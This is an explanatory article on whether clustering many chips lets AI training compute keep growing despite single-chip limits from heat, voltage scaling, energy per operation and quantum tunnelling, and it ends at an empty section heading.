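# Computing clusters and the physical limits of single chips in the growth of AI compute

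## The argument that clusters remove the limit on computing power

A computing cluster is a group of processors that work on one task and exchange data over a network. AI developers use clusters to train their largest models and to run the finished models for customers. A model's compute is the total arithmetic that goes into it. Models improve with compute at a fairly regular rate. According to the 2023 Asterisk magazine essay *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*, OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model with ten times the compute has about 11 percent lower loss, a measure of its prediction error.

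Any single chip can do only so much of this arithmetic. Its circuits give off heat that a cooling system has to remove, and quantum effects let current leak through insulating layers a few atoms thick. Some writers conclude that AI progress must slow as chips approach these limits. Others reply that a developer who cannot buy a faster chip can buy more chips. Set out in full, the reply has four steps:

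1. Heat and quantum effects bound what one chip can compute in a given time.
2. Engineers can join chips in any number.
3. Developers can divide the work of AI among the joined chips.
4. Therefore the limits of the chip set no ceiling on the compute available to AI.

This conclusion is narrower than the claim that computing power for AI is unbounded. Even if the chip sets no limit, the network between chips, the electricity supply, the output of chip factories, or the structure of the work itself still may. The broader claim needs the further premise that nothing outside the chip sets a limit either, and the four steps do not support that premise.

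The computer industry has already shifted once from making processors faster to using more of them. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, writes that Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its power density required awkward cooling. Manufacturers then put several processing cores on each chip. Markov notes that spreading work over slower cores at lower voltage saves energy as long as the overhead of dividing the work is small, a condition that also applies to clusters.

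### Chips, accelerators and networks

Manufacturers print many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. In the strict sense, a "chip" is a single die. An accelerator is a processor built for AI arithmetic, and it may contain several dies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the examples of Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium series and Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips.

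Computing work is measured in FLOPs, each one an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. Because newer accelerators are faster, analysts often count hardware in H100-equivalents, its computing power relative to one H100. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s.

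An accelerator can't always do useful work at its peak rate because it has to wait for data from memory and other processors. The share of the peak rate that it achieves on useful work is called its utilisation, which Asterisk put at 30 to 75 percent at best.

How long an accelerator waits for another machine depends on two properties of the connection. Bandwidth is the amount of data the connection carries per second. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however small the message is. The total time for a transfer is roughly

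transfer time = latency + (size of message ÷ bandwidth).

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a one-kilometre fibre. If the fibre carries 50 gigabytes per second, a one-gigabyte message takes 20 milliseconds to send, so the travel time hardly matters, and a second fibre would cut the total time almost in half. A one-kilobyte message takes only 0.02 microseconds to send, so nearly all of its delay is travel time, and a second fibre would barely reduce it. Engineers can increase bandwidth by adding cables, but to reduce the travel time they have to move the machines closer together.

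### What happens in training

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training changes the parameters in a long series of steps, each of which uses one batch of data. For a language model, the data consist of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the batch size is the number of tokens the model processes before each change to its parameters.

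A step begins with the forward pass. The computer passes the batch through the layers in order, combining it with each layer's parameters, until the last layer produces a prediction. It then measures the prediction's error. In the backward pass, it works back from that error through the layers and calculates, for each parameter, how much a slight change would affect the error. The update then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. The next step uses the new parameters, so it cannot begin until the update is finished.

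For each training token, the forward pass takes roughly two FLOP per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass takes roughly four. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, needs a forward pass but no backward pass or parameter update. Requests from different users do not depend on one another, so a developer can send them to separate machines. The claim that AI work can be divided among chips is therefore most plausible for inference. Training is harder to divide because every part of the cluster contributes to one shared set of parameters.

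### A frontier training run on one accelerator

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known in September 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Developers rarely publish such figures, and later runs may well have used more.

The compute of a run is the product of four quantities:

compute = training time × number of accelerators × peak rate × utilisation.

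An H100 running without interruption at its peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 16,000 years, to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At a more realistic utilisation of 40 percent, it would take about 40,000 years. An accelerator a hundred times as fast would still take well over a century.

To finish the same run in 100 days, a developer needs about 58,000 accelerators that each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 145,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. Frontier training already depends wholly on clusters, and the capacity of a single chip stopped limiting the compute used to train a model years ago. The dispute is about how much further clustering can go.

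Longer training runs are no substitute for more machines. Hardware and algorithms improve during a run, so a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake one who started early and trained for years. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

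### Supporters and opponents

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) makes a cautious version of the argument. It says that physical limits on transistor size and energy efficiency may slow the improvement of individual GPUs this decade, but predicts only a limited effect on the growth of compute, because that growth has come mainly from using more GPUs rather than from improving their performance. It does not claim that compute can grow without limit, and the same passage warns that chip production may hold developers back.

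The published figures partly support this argument, since larger numbers of chips account for the largest share of the growth in training compute, but less than half. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40 percent of the growth to larger numbers of chips, 33 percent to longer training runs and 27 percent to better chips.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020. If the same shares apply to that rate, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.9 per year, the length of runs by 1.7 and the performance of chips by 1.5. If chips stopped improving, compute would still grow by a factor of about 3.2 per year, or 1.9 if runs also stopped getting longer. A halt in chip progress would therefore slow the growth of compute considerably but not end it. To keep up the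 old pace by adding chips alone, a developer would need five times as many every year, and 125 times as many after three years.

A 2023 essay in Asterisk argued the opposite, that an AI company could not simply buy more and more GPUs because memory would be the limit. Over twenty years, the peak speed of processors had grown 90,000-fold, but the bandwidth of their memory had grown only 30-fold. By the essay's calculation, if memory were the limiting factor, training compute could grow no more than 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, and GPT-5 would arrive around 2040.

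That scenario is now out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Grok 4 used about 25 times the compute that outside analysts usually estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model. The limit in the calculation is a real problem for a single accelerator, but each accelerator in a cluster has its own memory, so the cluster's total memory bandwidth grows with the number of machines. The essay's point about utilisation has held up better. Utilisation falls as the number of processors rises, because they spend more of their time sending data to one another.

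Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) argues that GPU performance per unit of cost peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have added one-time improvements, such as circuits for matrix arithmetic, faster memory and shorter number formats. He accepts that larger models perform better. But steady improvement takes exponentially growing resources, and he thinks that better GPUs used to offset this growth and no longer do. He gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years", a period that runs to the end of 2027.

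Dettmers argues that developers cannot keep paying for more chips. He does not deny that they can join more chips together, so his objection applies to the extra premise that "unbounded" requires and not to the four steps. His claim about cost is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which training compute grows 5-fold per year and training cost 3.5-fold. At those rates, a dollar still buys about 40 percent more compute each year. Cost-effectiveness has therefore not stalled yet, but the figures do not settle whether it soon will, because some of the gain presumably comes from the shorter number formats that Dettmers regards as nearly exhausted.

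Dan Fu, an academic who also works for the AI cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers directly. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his view that developers greatly underuse the chips they have, and that better joint design of software and hardware could bring another tenfold gain in performance. In a debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Fu added that today's models do not yet reflect the newest hardware and clusters. Both points have some merit, but utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent. Raising it from 30 percent can contribute a factor of 3.3 at most, which is less than one year of growth at the recent rate, so the rest of a tenfold gain has to come from other sources.

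### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "unbounded," which can mean that no finite limit exists, that any limit lies above the scales forecast for the next decade, or that each added machine contributes as much as the last. These claims need different evidence, and a person can consistently accept one and reject another.

Computing power has a finite limit because the Earth holds a finite amount of material and signals travel no faster than light. That limit is extremely remote. Markov cites two calculations from basic physical constants that would allow Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue for another 150 and 600 years. He considers such results too loose to obstruct practical computers. The claim that compute has no limit is therefore literally false, but a developer can't learn anything about the next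 cluster from that.

A claim about the coming decade requires forecasts of demand and supply. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fivefold each year, it would increase by a factor of almost 10 million in ten years. Whether that can happen depends on electricity, chip production and money, and little on fundamental physics. Epoch AI expects present trends to continue through 2030, which covers less than half of the decade.

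Measurements of real clusters are needed to test the claim that every added machine contributes as much as the last, but theory already rules it out as a general law for a single task. Markov reports a result that the computer scientist David Fisher published in 1988. It assumes an unlimited number of processors that fill three-dimensional space and exchange signals at a finite speed. In *t* units of time, a processor can receive results only from others within a distance proportional to *t*. The number of processors within that distance grows as *t*³, and each has time for at most about *t* operations. Together they can contribute no more than about *t*⁴ operations to the answer, so a task of *T* operations takes at least a time proportional to the fourth root of *T*. The minimum time therefore doubles when the task is sixteen times as large, no matter how many processors are available.

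Fisher's bound shows that returns to added machines must eventually fall, but because it leaves out constant factors, it doesn't show whether they fall at a thousand accelerators or at a billion. Falling returns also don't by themselves stop a cluster from growing. If half of every added machine's work is wasted, a developer can still double a cluster's useful output by tripling its size, as long as someone will pay for the wasted half.

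## Heat and the energy used per operation

A chip turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat, and this limits computing in two ways. A cooling system can remove only so many watts from one piece of silicon, and every operation uses some energy no matter which chip performs it. Adding chips solves the cooling problem because each has its own surface and cooler, but it does not reduce the energy used per operation.

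### Switching power and Dennard scaling

A transistor is a switch, and the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, determines whether current can flow through it. To operate the switch, a circuit puts charge on the gate and on the wire that leads to it, and later drains the charge away. The stored energy ends up as heat. A chip's power consumption is therefore

P = aCV²f + leakage

where C is the capacitance of the gates and wires (the charge they hold per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. The activity factor a is the share of the capacitance that the chip charges in a typical cycle. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put it at about 10 percent for practical chips. (CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all processors.) Leakage is the power lost to current that flows through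 transistors when they are off. Because the voltage enters as a square, halving it cuts the switching energy to a quarter.

For about thirty years, chipmakers loosely followed a method for making transistors smaller without making chips hotter. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM, 1974) introduced this method. Dennard scaling, as it is now known, divides the voltage and every length in the transistor by a factor S. The capacitance then falls by a factor of S, because the gate's area shrinks by S² while the insulating layer beneath it becomes S times thinner. The transistor also switches S times as fast. The first column of figures below shows how these changes affect the power per square centimetre, and the second shows the effect if the voltage stays constant.

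| Quantity | Voltage divided by S | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/S | 1/S |
| Voltage squared | 1/S² | 1 |
| Clock frequency | S | S |
| Switching power per transistor | 1/S² | 1 |
| Transistors per square centimetre | S² | S² |
| Switching power per square centimetre | 1 | S² |

A new generation of manufacturing typically had an S of about 1.4, which doubled the number of transistors in a given area. Under Dennard scaling, the transistors run 40 percent faster and the chip gives off no more heat than before, but if the voltage stays fixed, the same step doubles the heat.

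Dennard and colleagues tested the recipe with S = 5, which shortened the transistor's channel from 5 micrometres to 1. They built transistors to both designs and measured how current varied with voltage. The two sets of curves nearly coincided after they rescaled the axes by five. They concluded that "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged" however many circuits a designer adds to a chip.

In practice chips did get hotter. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 review by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues from Stanford, Intel and IBM, reports that power density rose 30-fold even while the voltage was falling roughly as the recipe required. Designers had been doubling the clock frequency with each generation, more than the smaller transistors alone would have allowed. So the industry had already used up much of its cooling margin when the voltage stopped falling.

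### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate reaches a threshold voltage. Below the threshold the current does not stop altogether. Electrons in the silicon have a spread of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier that holds the rest back. As the gate voltage drops, the current falls exponentially, and at room temperature a tenfold reduction takes at least

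(kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. The size of the transistor does not appear in this formula.

Suppose that a transistor has a threshold of 300 millivolts. With the gate at zero, its leakage is 100,000 times smaller than the current at the threshold. If an engineer shrinks it with S = 2 and lowers the threshold to 150 millivolts, the leakage is only about 300 times smaller, so it has risen more than 300-fold relative to the current at the threshold. Real transistors fall short of the ideal 60 millivolts. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, a 100-fold reduction in leakage takes about 160 millivolts. (Electrons also tunnel through insulation that is too thin, but that is a separate leak and depends on the transistor's dimensions.)

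Dennard and colleagues had already warned in their 1974 paper that a transistor's behaviour below its threshold voltage does not scale, and that designers of room-temperature devices would have to accept this. They considered cooling the chip in proportion to the shrink, to about 60 K for a fivefold shrink (S = 5), but this would have disrupted other parts of their scaling method.

Lowering the supply voltage while keeping the threshold voltage fixed saves energy but slows the transistor, because its speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. The supply voltage fell from 5 volts in the mid-1990s to roughly 1.3 volts when the smallest features measured 130 nanometres. Since then it has fallen only to about 0.7 volts.

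Leakage has been more manageable than engineers feared. In the early 2000s, the industry forecast that it would exceed switching power within the decade. Then manufacturers introduced the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and controls the current much better. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of the older type, the number in an H100, would leak about 520 watts, while the same number of low-leakage FinFETs would leak about a hundredth of a watt. A real accelerator probably leaks more than that, because designers accept some leakage in exchange for speed. But a FinFET still needs at least 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current, so it did not allow voltage to start falling again.

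The lowest practical supply voltage is uncertain. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but its "on" current would then be only about four times its "off" current, and Ho and colleagues doubt that anyone could build complex logic with such a small difference. They cite studies that place the most energy-efficient voltage near 0.2 volts. At lower voltages a circuit becomes so slow that it loses more energy to leakage during each operation than it saves on switching. Other engineers consider 0.5 volts the practical minimum. Switching energy would fall by a factor of 12 if the supply dropped from 0.7 to 0.2 volts, but only by half if it dropped to 0.5 volts.

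### Slower clocks, more cores and dark silicon

With the voltage nearly fixed, chipmakers could no longer raise the clock frequency without overheating the chip. Clock speeds levelled off around 2005, and manufacturers used the extra transistors for additional processing cores. *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) describes the change as partly a response to the failure of Dennard scaling. Accelerators take the same approach much further. An H100 runs at about 1.8 GHz, less than half the speed of the processor that Intel cancelled in 2004, and gets its performance by carrying out thousands of operations per cycle.

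Spreading work over slower cores saves energy because slower cores need less voltage, so the saving shrinks as the voltage approaches its minimum. Horowitz and colleagues consider the overhead of distributing the work and collecting the results to be modest.

Adding cores created another heat problem. If the voltage is fixed, the clock frequency rises by a factor of S and the cooler can remove no more heat than before, a chip can run only 1/S² of its transistors at full speed. The rest, called dark silicon, has to stay off or run slowly at any given moment to keep the chip within its power limit. With an S of 1.4, the share that can run at full speed halves every generation and falls to 3 percent after five. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues warned in 2011 that this might soon limit the number of cores, just as heat had limited the speed of a single core. Under some projections from that time,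 more than half of a chip would be dark at the 8-nanometre generation.

Chipmakers reduced the problem by no longer raising clock speeds, which makes power density grow by a factor of S per generation instead of S². They also filled chips with specialised circuits that do not all run at the same time. Part of an H100, for example, handles number formats that a given program does not use. Specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic use less energy per operation than general ones because many arithmetic units share the same control logic. Dark silicon therefore did more to encourage accelerator design than to hinder it, although designers can specialise a circuit only so far before it becomes useless for other work.

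### How heat leaves a chip

Heat flows from the silicon through a layer of thermal paste or solder into a block of metal, and from there into air or liquid. Each layer resists the flow, and the resistances add up. The silicon settles at the temperature where heat leaves as fast as the chip produces it:

temperature rise = power × thermal resistance

If the silicon is allowed to reach 90 °C and the coolant arrives at 45 °C, the total thermal resistance must stay below 0.064 °C per watt for a 700-watt accelerator and below 0.02 °C per watt for a 2,300-watt one.

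*NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists a die area of 814 mm² for Hopper, the design used in the H100, and more than 1,600 mm² for Blackwell, which joins two dies. According to NVIDIA, Hopper draws up to 700 watts, and Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 version of Blackwell, draws up to 1,400. Dividing power by area gives a rough heat density of about 86 watts per square centimetre for Hopper and 88 for Blackwell Ultra, more than ten times that of a kitchen hotplate. These figures somewhat overstate the heat from the dies, since the power ratings also cover the memory beside them, but individual spots on a die can run much hotter than the average.

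Rubin, Blackwell's successor for 2026, produces more heat per unit area. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each of its two dies at around 800 mm². Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relays an unofficial report that Nvidia raised Rubin's power rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts. If that report is correct, Rubin's heat density is about 144 watts per square centimetre, two-thirds more than the H100's.

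Air still cools many H100 servers, but the large Blackwell and Rubin racks use cold plates, which are metal blocks with liquid flowing through them. The switch to liquid happened mainly because air cooling would need too much air, not because of heat density, which hardly changed between Hopper and Blackwell. Removing 1,400 watts with a coolant that warms by 10 °C takes about 7,000 litres of air per minute or 2 litres of water, and a Blackwell Ultra rack holds 72 accelerators. Liquid cooling lets engineers pack machines closely, which keeps the connections between them short.

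ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Rubin racks take in cooling liquid at 45 °C and that their compute trays have no fans. Outdoor air is almost always cooler than that, so a data center can often cool the liquid without refrigeration.

Engineers can remove several more layers of thermal resistance by etching the coolant channels into the silicon itself. David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease demonstrated this at Stanford in 1981 with a test chip that gave off 790 watts per square centimetre while running 71 °C hotter than the incoming water. At the same thermal resistance, a rise of 45 °C would allow 500 watts per square centimetre, about three and a half times Rubin's reported figure. Microsoft reported in September 2025 that in laboratory tests such channels removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise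 inside a GPU by 65 percent. Better cooling could therefore let a single accelerator draw several times more power, but these are laboratory results, and a product would also need channels that work for years without clogging or leaking.

Stacking dies quickly uses up this room. A stack of four H100 dies would produce four times the heat of one, but all of it would have to leave through the same 814 mm², at 344 watts per square centimetre. The dies at the bottom get hottest because their heat has to pass through every die above. If each of *n* dies produces power P, and each boundary between neighbouring dies has thermal resistance R, the heat flowing through the boundaries is P, 2P, 3P and so on towards the top. The bottom die is then hotter than the top one by P × R × n(n − 1)/2, or 6PR for four dies and 28PR for eight. Memory makers can stack twelve dies because memory gives off comparatively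 little heat, but stacks of processors would need coolant between the layers or much slower clocks.

### The energy cost of an operation today

More than half of a chip's energy probably goes into moving data. According to typical figures that Ho and colleagues collected for recent processors, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Sending one bit across the chip uses 0.6 picojoules, sending it to another chip uses 1 to 10, and fetching it from main memory uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about as much energy as 500 operations, which is practical only because programs use the number many times after fetching it. Shrinking the transistors does not reduce the energy used to move data by much, because the capacitance of a wire per centimetre has hardly changed in fifteen years.

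The whole H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule at its peak rate, or about 0.7 picojoules per operation. Arithmetic uses about a fifth of that energy.

Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. The efficiency of GPUs that use 32-bit numbers also doubled about every 2.7 years over the preceding 15 years. At that pace, efficiency grows 29 percent a year, while frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. The energy used by the largest training run therefore rises almost fourfold each year.

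Shorter number formats have made recent progress look faster than this. According to NVIDIA's figures, peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic rose from 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on Hopper to 5 × 10¹⁵ on Blackwell Ultra while maximum power doubled, so operations per joule improved by only 25 percent in about three years. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers added another factor of three. Dettmers's complaint about one-time gains fits these figures well, because developers can't keep halving the number of bits, and not every part of training tolerates 4-bit arithmetic. However, peak rates and maximum power are crude measures, and improvements in memory and networking can raise the useful work per joule without changing either.

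### The floors on energy per operation

Thermodynamics sets a minimum for some kinds of computing. When a circuit erases a bit, two possible states become one, which lowers the entropy of the circuit by k ln 2. The surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy, so they receive at least

E = kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K

in heat. This is Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. To convert it into FLOP, one has to estimate how many bits an operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note that they themselves call rough, assume about ten for 8-bit arithmetic, because two 8-bit numbers go in, one comes out, and the intermediate steps erase a little more. This gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, millions of times better than current hardware.

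Conventional transistors will run into trouble long before that. Ho and colleagues estimate how far they can go by adding up two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × V²)

They put the energy per switch at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, because a smaller energy barrier would let thermal noise flip the transistors too often. They estimate that each operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches. The lower figure assumes that a tenth of the roughly 300 transistors in a 4-bit multiplier switch in a typical operation, and the upper figure allows for control circuits. They also assume that at least one wire charges with every switch, that the wires average 12.5 to 190 nanometres in length, and that the voltage is between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

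Drawing values at random from all these ranges, they arrive at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assume that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. The limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per joule, about 200 times what the H100 achieves. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the limit ranges from roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

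| Hardware or limit | Number format | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| H100, peak | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| H100, peak | 8-bit | 2.9 × 10¹² |
| Blackwell Ultra, peak | 8-bit | 3.6 × 10¹² |
| Blackwell Ultra, peak | 4-bit | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Rubin, whole 100-megawatt site | 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Limit for conventional transistors (Ho and colleagues) | 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer's limit (Davidson and colleagues) | 8-bit | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

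The figure for Rubin comes from Nvidia's claim, reported by ServeTheHome, that a 100-megawatt site can deliver 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for training. The gap between this figure and the limit for conventional transistors is about 340-fold. This is wider than the gap calculated from the H100 because shorter number formats have saved less energy in real hardware than the square rule predicts, but the difference is well within the uncertainty.

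Actual systems will probably stop short of the limit. The calculation covers the short wires inside an arithmetic unit but omits main memory, where much of the energy goes today. It also omits leakage, which matters more at 0.1 volts. If the 200-fold gain is achievable and efficiency continues to double every 2.7 years, reaching it will take about 21 years. The gain would offset just over three years of growth in training compute at the recent rate.

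### The energy bill of a cluster

At 700 watts per H100, a training run the size of Grok 4's consumes about 240 gigawatt-hours, whether it uses one H100 for 40,000 years or 145,000 for 100 days. The cluster gets around the limit on power per chip, but it uses more energy in total because it also has to power the network between the machines. Whether a site can obtain that much electricity depends on the power supply rather than the chips.

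Better cooling, on Earth or in orbit, lets a chip draw more watts and do more work per second, but the energy per operation stays roughly the same. It rises if the designer uses the extra cooling to run the chip faster at a higher voltage. Warm-water cooling saves energy that a site would otherwise use for refrigeration and fans, and cooler transistors leak a little less current. These savings are worthwhile, but they can't exceed the energy overhead they reduce.

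Refrigerating a chip could reduce the energy it uses per operation, because both Landauer's limit and the 60-millivolt rule are proportional to temperature. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the minimum energy to erase a bit is about a quarter of what it is at 300 K. But even an ideal refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 77 K to a room at 300 K. The total energy is therefore 3.9 times what the chip uses, which exactly cancels the saving. Practical transistors could still use less energy overall, because cooling lets them run at a lower voltage and their switching energy falls with the square of the voltage. Real refrigerators are much less efficient than ideal ones, however, and the extra energy they use offsets a good part of that saving.

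Reversible computing is a more serious challenge to the idea of a fixed energy cost. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, so in principle it can recover most of the energy it used. To do so it must charge its capacitors gradually. If a capacitor C charges to a voltage V over a time *t* through a resistance R, the current is CV/t, and the heat lost in the resistance is

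I²Rt = CV² × (RC/t)

A reversible circuit that takes ten times as long wastes a tenth of the energy. Neither Landauer's limit nor the estimate by Ho and colleagues rules this out. Ho and colleagues say that their figures do not cover reversible machines, as do Davidson and colleagues.

Reversible computing would save energy but run more slowly. A developer who slows every circuit tenfold needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. Developers would therefore use more chips and less energy, so a large enough supply of cheap chips could lower the cost of an operation. Leakage limits the savings, because a slower circuit leaks current for longer during each operation. Ho and colleagues point out that designers would also have to rework their circuits substantially.

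At recent prices, running more chips at lower speed to save energy costs more than it saves. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. A developer who bought twice as many chips and ran them at half speed to halve the energy use would spend an extra $30,000 for each original chip to save $1,500 in electricity. Chips would have to become at least 20 times cheaper relative to electricity for the savings to cover the extra cost.

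## Transistor size, chip area and where a chip ends

The number of transistors on a chip is their density multiplied by the chip's area. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², or about 98 million per square millimetre. A designer who wants more can make the transistors smaller or the chip larger. Quantum tunnelling makes it hard to shrink transistors further, while printing equipment and manufacturing defects make it hard to enlarge chips.

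### Tunnelling through a thin insulator

Current in a transistor flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, lies next to the channel and controls the current with its electric field. An insulating layer, which was made of silicon dioxide for decades, keeps electrons from flowing between the gate and the channel.

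In a shorter channel, the drain's electric field reaches further towards the source and weakens the gate's control of the current. Engineers used to compensate by thinning the insulator, which strengthens the gate's influence. *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* (Taur, 2002) puts the required thickness at a twentieth to a twenty-fifth of the channel's length. A 30-nanometre channel therefore needs 1.2 to 1.5 nanometres of silicon dioxide, only a few layers of atoms.

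An electron in the channel has too little energy to enter the insulator, so in classical physics it would always bounce back. In quantum mechanics, the electron's wave function continues into the insulator and decays exponentially there. If the layer is thin enough, a little of the wave reaches the far side, and the electron has a small chance of appearing there. This is called tunnelling, and its probability is roughly

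T ≈ exp(−2κd), with κ = √(2mφ)/ħ

where d is the thickness of the insulator, φ is the height of the barrier (the energy that the electron lacks), m is the electron's effective mass inside the insulator and ħ is the reduced Planck constant.

*MOS Gate Dielectrics*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Saraswat, gives a barrier of 3.1 electronvolts between silicon and silicon dioxide. If the effective mass is 0.4 times that of a free electron, κ is 5.7 per nanometre. Removing 0.2 nanometres of insulator, about the width of an atom, then multiplies the leakage by exp(2 × 5.7 × 0.2), or about 10.

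The exact factor depends on the effective mass, the barrier height and the voltage across the insulator, which tilts the barrier and lowers its average height. At one volt, Saraswat's formula for a tilted barrier gives a factor of about 8 in the exponential term. In *The relentless march of the MOSFET gate oxide thickness to zero* (2000), Timp, Bude and colleagues at Bell Labs used an effective mass of 0.5 and a barrier of 3.15 electronvolts, which would give a factor of 13 for an untilted barrier. They measured the leakage through oxides of various thicknesses and compared it with a quantum calculation in which only the thickness was adjustable. The calculation matched the measurements from 3.1 down to 1.3 nanometres, a range over which the tenfold rule implies a billionfold rise in leakage. Because it did so while assuming no defects in the oxide, cleaner manufacturing could not have helped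 much.

Taur estimates that a chip can tolerate about 10 amperes of leakage per square centimetre of gate. The gates in his example cover roughly 0.1 square centimetres, so the total is about one ampere. This limit means the gate insulator must be at least 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres thick. Making it another 0.4 nanometres thinner would raise the leakage to about 100 amperes. Lowering the voltage would help little, because this leakage depends only weakly on voltage.

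Timp and colleagues put the minimum thickness of the oxide layer at 1.3 nanometres and also explain this limit by the layer's structure. An ideal barrier must be about 0.7 nanometres thick, and the roughness of its two surfaces adds at least 0.6. In one of their samples, the oxide was only about five silicon atoms thick, and at least two of those atoms belonged to the surfaces, where the material insulates less well.

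### Better insulators and gates on several sides

The gate's control over the channel depends on the capacitance between them, which is proportional to the insulator's permittivity divided by its thickness. Permittivity measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field. An insulator with four times the permittivity of silicon dioxide can be four times as thick and give the gate the same control. Chipmakers began replacing silicon dioxide with hafnium-based insulators in 2007.

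Hafnium oxide's barrier is only about half as high as silicon dioxide's, which offsets part of the gain from the thicker layer. Because κ depends on the square root of the barrier height, it falls by about 30 percent while the thickness quadruples, so the exponent 2κd becomes almost three times as large. Real transistors gain less because a thin layer of silicon dioxide usually remains under the hafnium oxide.

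Engineers also changed the shape of the transistor. Kelin Kuhn of Intel explains the benefit with a formula in *Considerations for Ultimate CMOS Scaling* (Kuhn, 2012). The electric fields of the source and drain reach into the channel over a distance of about

λ = √(ε₁t₁t₂ / Nε₂)

where t₁ and t₂ are the thicknesses of the silicon channel and the insulator, ε₁ and ε₂ are their permittivities, and N is the number of sides that the gate covers. A channel about six times as long as λ works well. Silicon has three times the permittivity of silicon dioxide, so with 6 nanometres of silicon and 1 nanometre of oxide, the channel has to be about 25 nanometres long if the gate covers one side. A fin with the gate on three sides allows 15 nanometres, and a gate all the way around allows 13. An engineer who wanted the same improvement from a thinner insulator would have to remove three-quarters of it.

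A fin also fits more channel width into the same area of the chip. In Kuhn's example, fins 50 nanometres high and 10 wide stand 40 nanometres apart, centre to centre. Current can flow along both sides and the top of each fin, so every 40 nanometres of surface provides 110 nanometres of channel width. Intel put such transistors into production with its 22-nanometre generation. The latest designs stack several horizontal sheets of silicon and surround each one with the gate.

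Thinner silicon is also better according to Kuhn's formula, but there is little room left to thin it. Below about 5 nanometres, electron confinement raises the threshold voltage and changes how the electrons scatter.

### Tunnelling from source to drain

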